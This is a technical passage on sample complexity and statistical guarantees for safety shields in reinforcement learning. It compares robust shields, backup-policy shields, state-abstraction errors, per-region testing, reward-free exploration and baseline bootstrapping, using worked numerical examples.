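Some parts of a model don't affect whether the property holds. Suilen and colleagues learn only the transitions on paths towards the states named in the property. A shield can likewise skip any state from which the agent cannot reach an unsafe state within the horizon. Skipping half of the state-action pairs halves the number of samples needed.

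Not every decision needs a precise estimate. If 15 of 30 samples on the ledge end in a fall, the interval for the probability of a fall runs from about 6% to 94%, which is enough to show that the risk is above a limit of 5%. Under the same limit, the shield needs far more data before it can permit an action with a true risk of 4%.

The largest reduction in samples is hard to predict. An error in the transition probabilities affects the computed risk only to the extent that the possible next states differ in risk. If their risks differ by at most 0.02, a total variation distance of 0.02 changes the computed risk by at most 0.0004 per step, or 0.04 over 100 steps, instead of the 0.87 above. The backward computation takes this into account, so an engineer can compute the worst-case risk after a modest number of samples and stop if it is low enough. The figure of 150 billion applies when the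 accuracy must be guaranteed in advance, without knowing anything about the risks.

Suilen and colleagues also offer a method, linearly updating intervals, that needs very little data but gives up the guarantee. It treats the starting interval as if it came from a certain number of earlier observations, then averages it with the new counts. New data that contradict an interval can widen it again, so the method suits environments that change.

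Suppose the starting interval is close to the full range from 0 to 1 and counts as 5 to 10 observations, the strengths that Brorholt and colleagues use. After 50 falls in 1,000 samples, the new interval runs from 5.0% to 5.9%, while the Hoeffding interval runs from 0 to 12.7%. If the true chance is 5%, the number of falls in 1,000 samples varies by about 7 either way, and the new interval contains the true chance only about 45% of the time. More data make it less likely to contain the truth, because its width shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the sampling error only in proportion to 1/√n. The interval still converges to the right value, but a shield that uses its upper end as a worst case is less cautious than it appears.

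### Shields built from far fewer samples

Galesloot and colleagues tested their shield on four benchmarks with two methods that use a policy's recorded data to improve on it. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

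The theorem probably doesn't explain these results. The Pacman model has about 472,000 state-action pairs, and the risk limit is 1%. Hoeffding intervals of ±0.01 would take about 80,000 samples per pair, or 38 billion in all. With less data, many states will have no action that passes, and the shield then permits the actions closest to passing. This fallback has no guarantee, but the experiments suggest that even a rough ranking of actions by worst-case risk is useful.

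Hamel-De le Court and colleagues (2026) limit the risk of the whole run. The agent starts with a risk budget, such as 5%. For each action it considers, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. The shield accepts a choice only if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, is no larger than the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the lowest worst-case risk achievable from that state, so the agent can always keep to its budget. The 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues works much the same way but needs the exact probabilities.

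The new shield uses Clopper-Pearson intervals and divides the error probability among all transitions. It is sound in the sense that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield stays within the limit. The engineer must know either the graph or the smallest probability of any possible transition.

A second theorem limits how much reward the shield can cost. As a fraction of the full range of possible returns, the loss is at most

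γᵀ + Tη / (κ + Tη),

plus further terms for errors in the computed risks. Here η is the largest total variation distance between the true next-state distribution and any other that the intervals allow. κ is the margin by which some policy beats the safety limit, and T is a number of steps chosen to make the sum as small as possible. The loss therefore approaches 0 as the intervals shrink, apart from numerical error.

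However, the number of samples required is discouragingly large. Suppose γ = 0.99, the limit is 5% and some policy has no risk, so κ = 0.05. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10% then requires η to be about 0.000011. In the 400-state model with Hoeffding intervals, this takes more than 700 billion samples per state-action pair.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues needed far fewer samples in their experiments, which used two versions each of a media-streaming task, Pacman and a grid world with coloured bombs. They took between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair from a simulator, with an overall confidence of 95%. With few samples, the robust shields kept agents much safer than required, but the agents earned little reward. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. With more samples, the returns approached those of a shield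 that knew the true probabilities.

In a model with 6,400 transitions, 20,000 samples per state-action pair give Hoeffding intervals of about ±0.018. With intervals that wide, the general formula would give a useless bound over 100 steps. The good returns suggest that model errors do much less harm in these tasks than in the worst case. The safety measurements are weaker evidence because each evaluation used only 15 episodes. Even 15 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 18%, so confidence in the limit has to come from the soundness theorem.

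### A backup policy

*RECREG* describes a shield that trains two policies at once, a task policy that seeks reward and a backup policy that minimises risk. Before the task policy takes an action, the shield computes the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy. If the risk is at or above the budget for that step, the backup policy chooses the action instead.

The shield has three modes. The exact mode needs the true transition probabilities, and the model-based mode estimates them from counts. The model-free mode estimates the risk of each action directly, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite training.

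The paper's first theorem is meant to limit the probability that the agent violates the property during a whole run to at most ε, but its conditions are not quite sufficient. They require that the budgets for all steps add up to at most ε and that the backup policy's own risk from the start is below ε. Suppose ε is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, each with a budget of 0.05%. The first step has an unavoidable 4% chance of a crash. At each later step, the agent can choose between a safe action and one that crashes with probability 0.04%. The backup policy has a risk of 4%, so the conditions hold. But the shield permits all 99 risky actions, and the total risk is 1 − 0.96 × 0.9996⁹⁹, about 7.7%.

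A simple repair is to assign each violation to the last action that the task policy chose before it. The probability that a violation is assigned to a given step is at most that step's budget. Violations with no earlier task action are at most as likely as a violation by the backup policy alone. The total risk is therefore at most the backup policy's risk plus the sum of the budgets. In the example, the budgets should add up to 1%, not 5%.

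The model-based mode requires the total variation distance at every pair to be at most ε′/H\*, where ε′ is no larger than the step's budget and H\* is a horizon long enough to reveal any action whose risk exceeds the budget. According to the paper, this takes on the order of

(H\*/ε′)² · |S| · log(|A||S|/δ)

visits to each pair, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The factor |S| appears because the graph is unknown, so any state might come next. The small budgets make the requirement severe. With H\* = 100 and a budget of 0.0005 per step, the distance must be below 0.000005. By the calculation above for an unknown graph, the 400-state model needs about 5.7 trillion visits to each pair.

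In practice, the shield reached the target safety level in nearly all of the small environments with far less data. It fell short mainly in larger ones, where exploration was harder. On each of four tasks with known probabilities, the exact mode earned more reward than the 2025 shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. In media streaming, the exact mode stayed safe in 95.1% of episodes, below the 96% target but within experimental error, while the 2025 shield stayed safe in 99.0%.

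For large environments, the paper replaces the table of counts with DreamerV3, a neural network that learns a latent model and uses it to simulate possible futures. The safety guarantee then depends on the model being accurate enough, which the counting theorem cannot establish for a neural network. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shielded agent scored higher than the alternatives and had few violations. But for one of the two safety rules tested, an agent without a shield also had few violations, because playing well largely meant following the rule.

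### Two errors inside one latent state

All of these counts assume that a state-action pair has one true next-state distribution. In a learned abstraction, φ may have merged many real states with different distributions into one latent state. Let p_s be the true distribution over next latent states from a real state s, let p̄ be the average of these distributions over the merged states, and let q be the model's distribution. Writing TV for the total variation distance, we have

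TV(p_s, q) ≤ TV(p̄, q) + TV(p_s, p̄).

The first term on the right is uncertainty about the average, which shrinks as the sample grows. The second is the variation among the merged states, which does not depend on the sample size.

In the running example, the ledge and ordinary ground share a latent state whose average chance of a fall is about 0.5%. After 58,800 samples, the interval is 0.5% ± 1%, but the second term at the ledge is still 0.495.

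This problem remains even with a settable simulator. The engineer can ask for a latent state, but the simulator has to start in one of the real states that map to it, and the average depends on how the engineer picks that state. The robust shielding theorem of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assumes a single true distribution for each abstract state and action, so it does not cover the merged ledge.

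If the engineer knew a bound v on the variation, widening every interval by v on each side would make the robust shield sound again. But at the ledge, v is 0.495, so the interval for a fall would stretch from 0 to about 51%. A shield with a 1% limit would then block both the ledge and the ordinary ground that shares its latent state. The agent could not cross either until the engineer split that latent state.

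When the real states are continuous, a finite sample cannot provide the limit v on the worst error unless the engineer assumes something about the states between the sampled ones. Suppose none of a million samples landed in a crack one millimetre wide. The samples could be exactly the same whether the crack is harmless or deadly, so no calculation from them can determine which it is.

The usual assumption is regularity, meaning that nearby states behave similarly. Suppose the total variation distance between the next-state distributions of two real states is at most L times the distance between the states. If every latent state covers a cell of width r, the next-state distributions within a cell differ by at most L·r. But the number of cells needed to cover the space, its covering number, grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. For d quantities that each range from 0 to 1, the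 covering number is (1/r)ᵈ.

The table shows what the bound requires with L = 1, r = 0.01, four actions, four possible next cells for each action, intervals of ±0.01 and δ = 0.1. Distance here means the largest difference in any one quantity.

| Dimensions | Cells | Samples per pair | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 52,000 | 21 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 75,000 | 3 billion |
| 3 | 1 million | 98,000 | 390 billion |
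| 6 | 1 trillion | 167,000 | 670 quadrillion |

These figures are for one-step accuracy only. If the variation may contribute at most 0.025 to a 100-step error, the cells have to be 40 times narrower. A drone's position and velocity alone make six dimensions, so it needs about four billion (40^6) times as many cells.

The assumption also fails when movement is deterministic. A tiny change in a drone's position can then change its next cell to the neighbouring one, and the total variation distance between the two next-cell distributions is 1. *Robustness to Model Approximation, Model Learning from Data, and Sample Complexity* (Zhou, Song and Yüksel, 2024) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which treats a move to a neighbouring cell as a small change. The paper covers models learned from either one long run or a simulator, on a fixed division of the state space.

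If the model's costs are correct, their bound limits the error in the lowest achievable total cost from any state to γK/(1 − γ) times the largest Wasserstein error over all states and actions. K limits how fast the lowest achievable total cost changes between states. It is at most C/(1 − γL), where C is the corresponding limit for the cost of one step and L now limits how fast the next-state distribution changes, measured in Wasserstein distance. With γ = 0.99 and C = L = 1, the bound allows an error of up to 9,900 times the largest Wasserstein error. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total cost lies between 0 and 100, and guaranteeing an error below 1 requires a Wasserstein error of about 0.0001 or less for every state and action.

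The formula works only if γL is below 1. At γ = 0.99, the distance between two nearby states may therefore grow by at most about 1% per step. At the edge of a cliff, two positions one centimetre apart can end up ten metres apart, so L is about 1,000. A crash also makes the cost jump from 0 to 1 at a boundary, which violates the limit on how fast costs may change. The regularity assumption is therefore least plausible at edges and obstacles, where a shield depends on it most.

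## Guarantees between the average and the worst case

When bounding the error for every state and action is impractical, an engineer can still get more than a single average. Some options only require analyzing the same runs differently, while others need a special simulator or billions of episodes.

### One loss for each region

Suppose the engineer divides the real states into regions, such as the main road, the ledge and the ordinary ground, and averages the model's error over the visits to each region separately. If region G has a share ξ(G) of the agent's time and an average error L_G, the overall loss is

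L_P = Σ ξ(G) · L_G.

The ledge's average error is 0.5, but the overall loss multiplies it by 0.001. Listing the regions separately removes that factor.

In the run of 33,424 steps, the agent visited the ledge 33 times and fell 17 times. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the real chance of a fall is 34% to 69%, which rules out the model's prediction of 0. If the engineer lists 100 regions and wants all 100 intervals to be right at once, Hoeffding's inequality gives 16% to 87% for the ledge, which is still far from 0. The visits are independent because the agent visits the ledge at most once per episode.

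Narrowing all 100 intervals to ±0.1 with the same overall confidence requires 415 visits to each region. The agent needs about 415,000 steps to visit the ledge that many times. If the run never enters a region, the interval for that region is 0 to 1.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes updating local error estimates while the agent operates and passing them to its planner and verifier. In one of the paper's examples, the model predicts that a route is safe because it has no data on the forklifts that use the route. The verifier should mark this route as uncertified. This is the right way to treat a region with no data, which an overall average leaves out.

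The regions have to be sets of real states, even though latent states would be convenient because the program has already computed them. If a latent state merges the ledge with ordinary ground, its average rate of falls is only about 0.5%. Once the engineer corrects the model to that figure, the predicted and observed rates agree, and the entry for that latent state shows no error while the real risk on the ledge is 50%. A region drawn by hand can hide a smaller danger in the same way.

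The engineer also has to choose the regions before looking at the data used to compute their intervals. One way is to search half of the run for places where surprising outcomes cluster, then compute the intervals from the other half. With 8 falls in 17 visits, the interval for the ledge is 23% to 72%.

### Starting tests where decisions depend on the model

With a simulator that can start in any state, the engineer doesn't have to wait for rare visits, but it is hard to know which states to start from. About 185 episodes that begin on the ledge are enough to estimate the chance of a fall to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, whereas running the original policy would take about 185,000 steps.

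*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) ranks states by how much the choice of action there affects safety. The method takes an MDP, a safety property and a deterministic policy. For each state, it computes the highest and lowest probability of staying safe over all the ways the policy might behave. A state's rank is the difference in this probability between its best and worst actions, assuming the safest choices afterwards. The method checks which action the policy takes in the highest-ranked states, removes the other actions there and recomputes the probabilities. The policy is known to be safe enough from a state once the lowest probability there reaches the required threshold, and known not to be once the highest falls below it.

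In a 196-state grid with lava and slippery tiles, 33 queries were enough to classify every state, 145 as safe and 51 as unsafe. When states were chosen at random, almost all of them had to be queried. Checks of drone policies from earlier work that had aimed for safety also found 15 and 775 states, at the two highest noise levels, in which the policy was unsafe although safe behaviour was possible.

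Pranger and colleagues tested a policy for an Atari skiing game with about 2.2 million states. They grouped similar states, ran the policy from 20% of the states in each group, and called a group safe if none of those runs failed. This reduced the number of tests by up to a factor of five, but it can miss unsafe states, and the formal guarantee no longer applies.

The guarantee also depends on the MDP being correct, because the method tests the policy and takes the model as given. In the faulty model of the fork, the main road has a risk of 5% and the ledge has a risk of 0, so the fork has a rank of 0.05. The ledge has a rank of 0 because the model predicts no falls there whatever the agent does. A ranking computed from a wrong model can therefore leave out the state where the model is wrong.

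To test the model for use in a shield, the engineer could instead start from every state-action pair that the shield permits. If the limit is 1%, the shield is wrong to permit a pair whose unmodelled chance of failure is above 1%. If 299 starts from a pair produce no immediate failure, the engineer can be 95% confident that the chance is below 1%. To be 95% confident about 1,000 permitted pairs at once, the engineer needs about 985 starts from each. A test on the ledge would expose the error after about two starts. Small risks can still accumulate even if every pair passes, since a 1% risk at each of 100 steps gives a 63% chance of failure overall.

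Without a simulator that can be set to a chosen state, a tester can reach a dangerous state by replaying the actions that lead to it. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a program that searches the environment for one successful run, backtracking whenever it reaches a failure. The program records boundary states, from which the agent can still avoid failure but some action may make failure unavoidable. Each test then replays the successful run up to a boundary state, or to a few steps before or after it, and lets the agent take over.

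*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that this relies on the successful run passing through boundary states that lead to all the unsafe states. At the fork, a search that tries the main road first and gets through will stop without reaching the ledge. Replays are also unreliable in a random environment. If wind has a 5% chance of diverting a drone at each step, a sequence of 50 actions goes as planned only about 8% of the time.

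### An error bound for every policy

A shield usually leaves the agent some choice, so its guarantee has to cover many policies. Let μ be the distribution of states and actions in the data. The coverage coefficient of a set of policies, also called the concentrability coefficient, is the largest value of

d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

over all policies in the set and all states and actions, where d is the policy's own visitation distribution. By the density-ratio inequality, the loss under any of these policies is at most the coefficient times the loss on the data.

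At the fork, the coefficient for the set of all policies is 100 with data from the original policy and 2 with data from a policy that takes each road half the time. Both datasets give a bound of 0.05 if the engineer knows the loss on each exactly. But a sampling error of ε in the loss becomes an error of 100ε in the first bound and 2ε in the second, so by Hoeffding's inequality the first needs 2,500 times as many samples for the same precision.

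Data can cover states and actions well without covering whole runs well. Suppose a corridor has 20 steps, and turning left or right at any step leads to the same next place. An agent that chooses at random turns right every time in about one run in a million. Yet for a policy that always turns right, the coefficient is 2, because both agents pass through the same places and the random agent turns right half the time. Jiang explains that reweighting recorded runs by importance ratios requires good coverage of whole runs, while fitting a model by maximum likelihood requires only good coverage of states and actions.

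The engineer still has to find policies that reach every state. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for finite MDPs with episodes of H steps:

1. For each state and each step of the episode, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and train policies to earn it.
2. Change those policies so that they choose a random action when they get there.
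3. Run policies drawn at random from the whole collection, and estimate the transition probabilities by counting.

When the invented reward is for the ledge, the agent learns to go there in every episode.

Some states are hard to reach under any policy, and the method ignores them. A state is δ-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it then with probability at least δ. For these states, the coverage coefficient is at most 2SAH, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. Leaving out the others costs little. There are at most SH combinations of state and step, any policy reaches an ignored one with probability below δ, and whatever happens afterwards changes the total reward by at most H. With δ = ε/(2SH²), the resulting error is at most

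SH · δ · H = ε/2.

With high probability, the model's expected total reward from the start is then within ε of the real value for all policies and reward functions simultaneously. If the reward is 1 on failure and 0 otherwise, this total is the probability of failure. A shield with a predicted failure rate of 0 would have a real rate of at most ε, a guarantee that was missing at the fork.

For a model with 400 states, 4 actions, episodes of 100 steps and ε = 0.05, δ is about 6 in a billion. The method therefore ignores only states that no policy reaches more often than about once in 160 million episodes.

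The number of episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε² when ε is very small, and the 2020 paper proves that no method can do better than H²S²A/ε². Without constants and logarithms, that lower limit is 2.6 trillion episodes for this model. The limit is this high partly because it allows a reward at every step, whereas a failure counts only once. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists later methods, the best of which needs about S²AH/ε² episodes when the total reward is at most 1. For this model, that is still 26 billion episodes, or 2.6 trillion steps.

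Sampling every pair in a simulator that can be set to any state would take about 39 billion steps for similar accuracy. Exploration takes about 65 times as many, but it works from the usual start, and the number of steps doesn't depend on how rare the rarest state is. It is unsuitable for a real robot because, by design, it visits every dangerous state it can find.

The guarantee also holds only for values at the start of an episode. If a rare gust carries a drone into a state that the method ignored, the model and the shield may both be wrong about every action there. The theorem assumes that the agent can tell the real states apart, so it doesn't cover a φ that merges them.

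### Falling back where data are scarce

Engineers who have only recorded data can't explore. They can, however, prevent the agent from relying on estimates with too few samples behind them.

The simplest rule is to block such actions. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses an estimated model that disables any action with no data in a given state. This can be unsafe when the state is rare. A car may have few records of emergency braking because emergencies are rare, and blocking the brakes would remove the only safe action.

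In *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017), if the data contain fewer than N samples of an action in some state, the new policy takes that action there with the same probability as the baseline, the policy that collected the data. It gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's real return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

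ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · log(2SA · 2ˢ / δ)) − predicted improvement.

In the exponent, s is the number of states, S, and V is the largest possible absolute return. *More for Less* (2023) notes that the predicted improvement is unknown until after training, so it can't be used to plan data collection. Without it, N is about 37 billion samples for the 400-state model with V = 1, γ = 0.99, ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.1.

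Laroche and colleagues tested the rule with thresholds such as 10 and 20, at which the formula guarantees nothing, and it still worked well. They generated 100,000 datasets from a grid of 25 cells where moves don't always go as intended. Ordinary learning from the data improved on the baseline on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with very large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that the data contained only one or two examples of them, and the learned policies exploited the resulting errors. Policies that followed the rule avoided these failures, apart from slight losses with a low threshold and very little data. A planner that assumed the worst case everywhere stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal.

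The drawback is a smaller improvement. In random environments with a poor baseline, the rule was too conservative when datasets were small, and ordinary learning did better. With a very good baseline, only the policies that used the rule stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs. The rule also slows learning, because the agent never takes an under-sampled action more often than the baseline did. If the baseline never takes an under-sampled action in some state, the action's probability there stays at 0. A variant lets the new policy take under-sampled actions less often than the baseline. It was safer and earned more reward in most of the experiments, but the proof doesn't cover it.

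The data contain 33 choices of the ledge at the fork. With N = 50, the agent has to keep taking the ledge 1% of the time, so its failure rate stays at 5.45%. With N = 20, the choice counts as well sampled. The model still predicts no falls, so the agent always takes the ledge and fails half the time. A longer run would have the same effect as lowering N, since the count eventually passes any fixed threshold. The rule protects against errors caused by too little data, but this error comes from φ.

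Counting also fails when states rarely repeat. In a helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues replaced counts with a measure of similarity to recorded states. A threshold of at least 8 improved even the worst 10% of runs. Delgrange and colleagues nevertheless consider the approach impractical in large environments.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a trusted controller as its fallback instead of a recorded policy. As in Bastani's shield, the learned policy may act only if the controller could still bring the robot back to a known safe region, but here the dynamics are unknown. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, forecasts the robot's movement. Where data are scarce, the forecasts are too uncertain and the controller takes over. The engineer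 must supply the controller and the safe region in advance, and the dynamics must be smooth.

### Generating doubtful states

Testers can also use a program to generate the states. Prashant and Easwaran (2026) do this in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* to improve a policy and tighten the bounds on how often it breaks a safety rule.

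They first train a policy for 100,000 episodes, along with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each observed image into a short code and can turn codes back into images. They then record 1,000 runs, label each one safe or unsafe, and use them to fit a strict and a lenient barrier certificate, functions that mark part of the code space as safe. States that only the lenient certificate marks as safe are considered doubtful. The policy trains for another 100,000 episodes that start in doubtful states or, if the simulator doesn't allow that, in ordinary start states that tend to lead to them.

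The table shows the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a violation, with a confidence parameter of 0.001. Ant is a four-legged walking robot.

| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11–0.41 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Then doubtful states | 0.09–0.18 | 0.10–0.15 |
| Then more ordinary training | 0.20–0.45 | 0.21–0.43 |
| Then adversarial curriculum | 0.09–0.24 | 0.10–0.19 |

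Starting from doubtful states gave the narrowest bounds in both tasks, with nearly the same reward as the best alternative. But the second phase changes the policy, so part of the improvement comes from safer behaviour rather than better measurement. Counting violations in 1,000 independent runs would give an interval at most 12 percentage points wide, narrower than either of the first-phase results, but it would not show where the policy seems safe, as the certificates do. Even after the second phase, the upper bounds of 15% and 18% are far too high for most safety uses.

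Prashant and Easwaran assume that the recorded runs are representative of deployment. The autoencoder also learns from states the agent has seen, so it is most likely to generate variations on them. If no run comes near the ledge, there is little reason to expect the program to generate states there.

### What still holds under a new shield

The table compares the five approaches. For fallback rules, it describes baseline bootstrapping.

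| Approach | What it covers | Access needed | Growth in sample size | Valid under a new shield? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per region | Average error in each visited region | Runs of the policy | 1/ε² visits per region, so more steps for rarer regions | Only if behaviour inside the region is unchanged |
| Targeted starts | The states and actions tested | Settable simulator, or replay | 1/ε² starts per pair, however rare | Yes |
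| Reward-free exploration | Start-state value of every policy | Freedom to run any policy | About S²AH/ε² episodes | Yes |
| Baseline bootstrapping | Return compared with the baseline | Recorded data and the baseline | N per pair, roughly S/(ζ²(1 − γ)⁴) if V = 1/(1 − γ) | Only if the new policy still obeys the rule |
| Scenario generation | Violation rate of the final policy | Runs, and ideally a settable simulator | More runs for certificates with more parameters | No |

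Targeted starts remain valid because the chance of a fall after a given action in a given real state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. But the new shield may permit untested pairs, which the engineer has to add to the list.

An engineer can use a table of regional losses to predict the new overall loss if the shield changes only how often the agent enters each region. When the shield at the fork raises the ledge's share of time from 0.001 to 0.1, the ledge's interval of 34% to 69% gives a new overall loss between 0.034 and 0.069, a range that includes the true value of 0.05. The engineer could have calculated this range before switching on the shield. If the shield also changes what the agent does inside a region, the old regional average no longer applies.

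Reward-free exploration requires the start states and the environment to stay the same, but the shield can change freely. Baseline bootstrapping is more fragile, because a shield added afterwards may block actions that the rule copied from the baseline. The engineer can avoid this by applying the shield first and optimising only over policies that satisfy both the shield and the rule, provided that the shield allows the copied actions.

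Refitting φ, unlike changing the shield, alters the model whose error the engineer measured. The engineer can still reuse the recorded real states by passing them through the new map and comparing the same outcomes with the new model's predictions, as long as the refit used other data.
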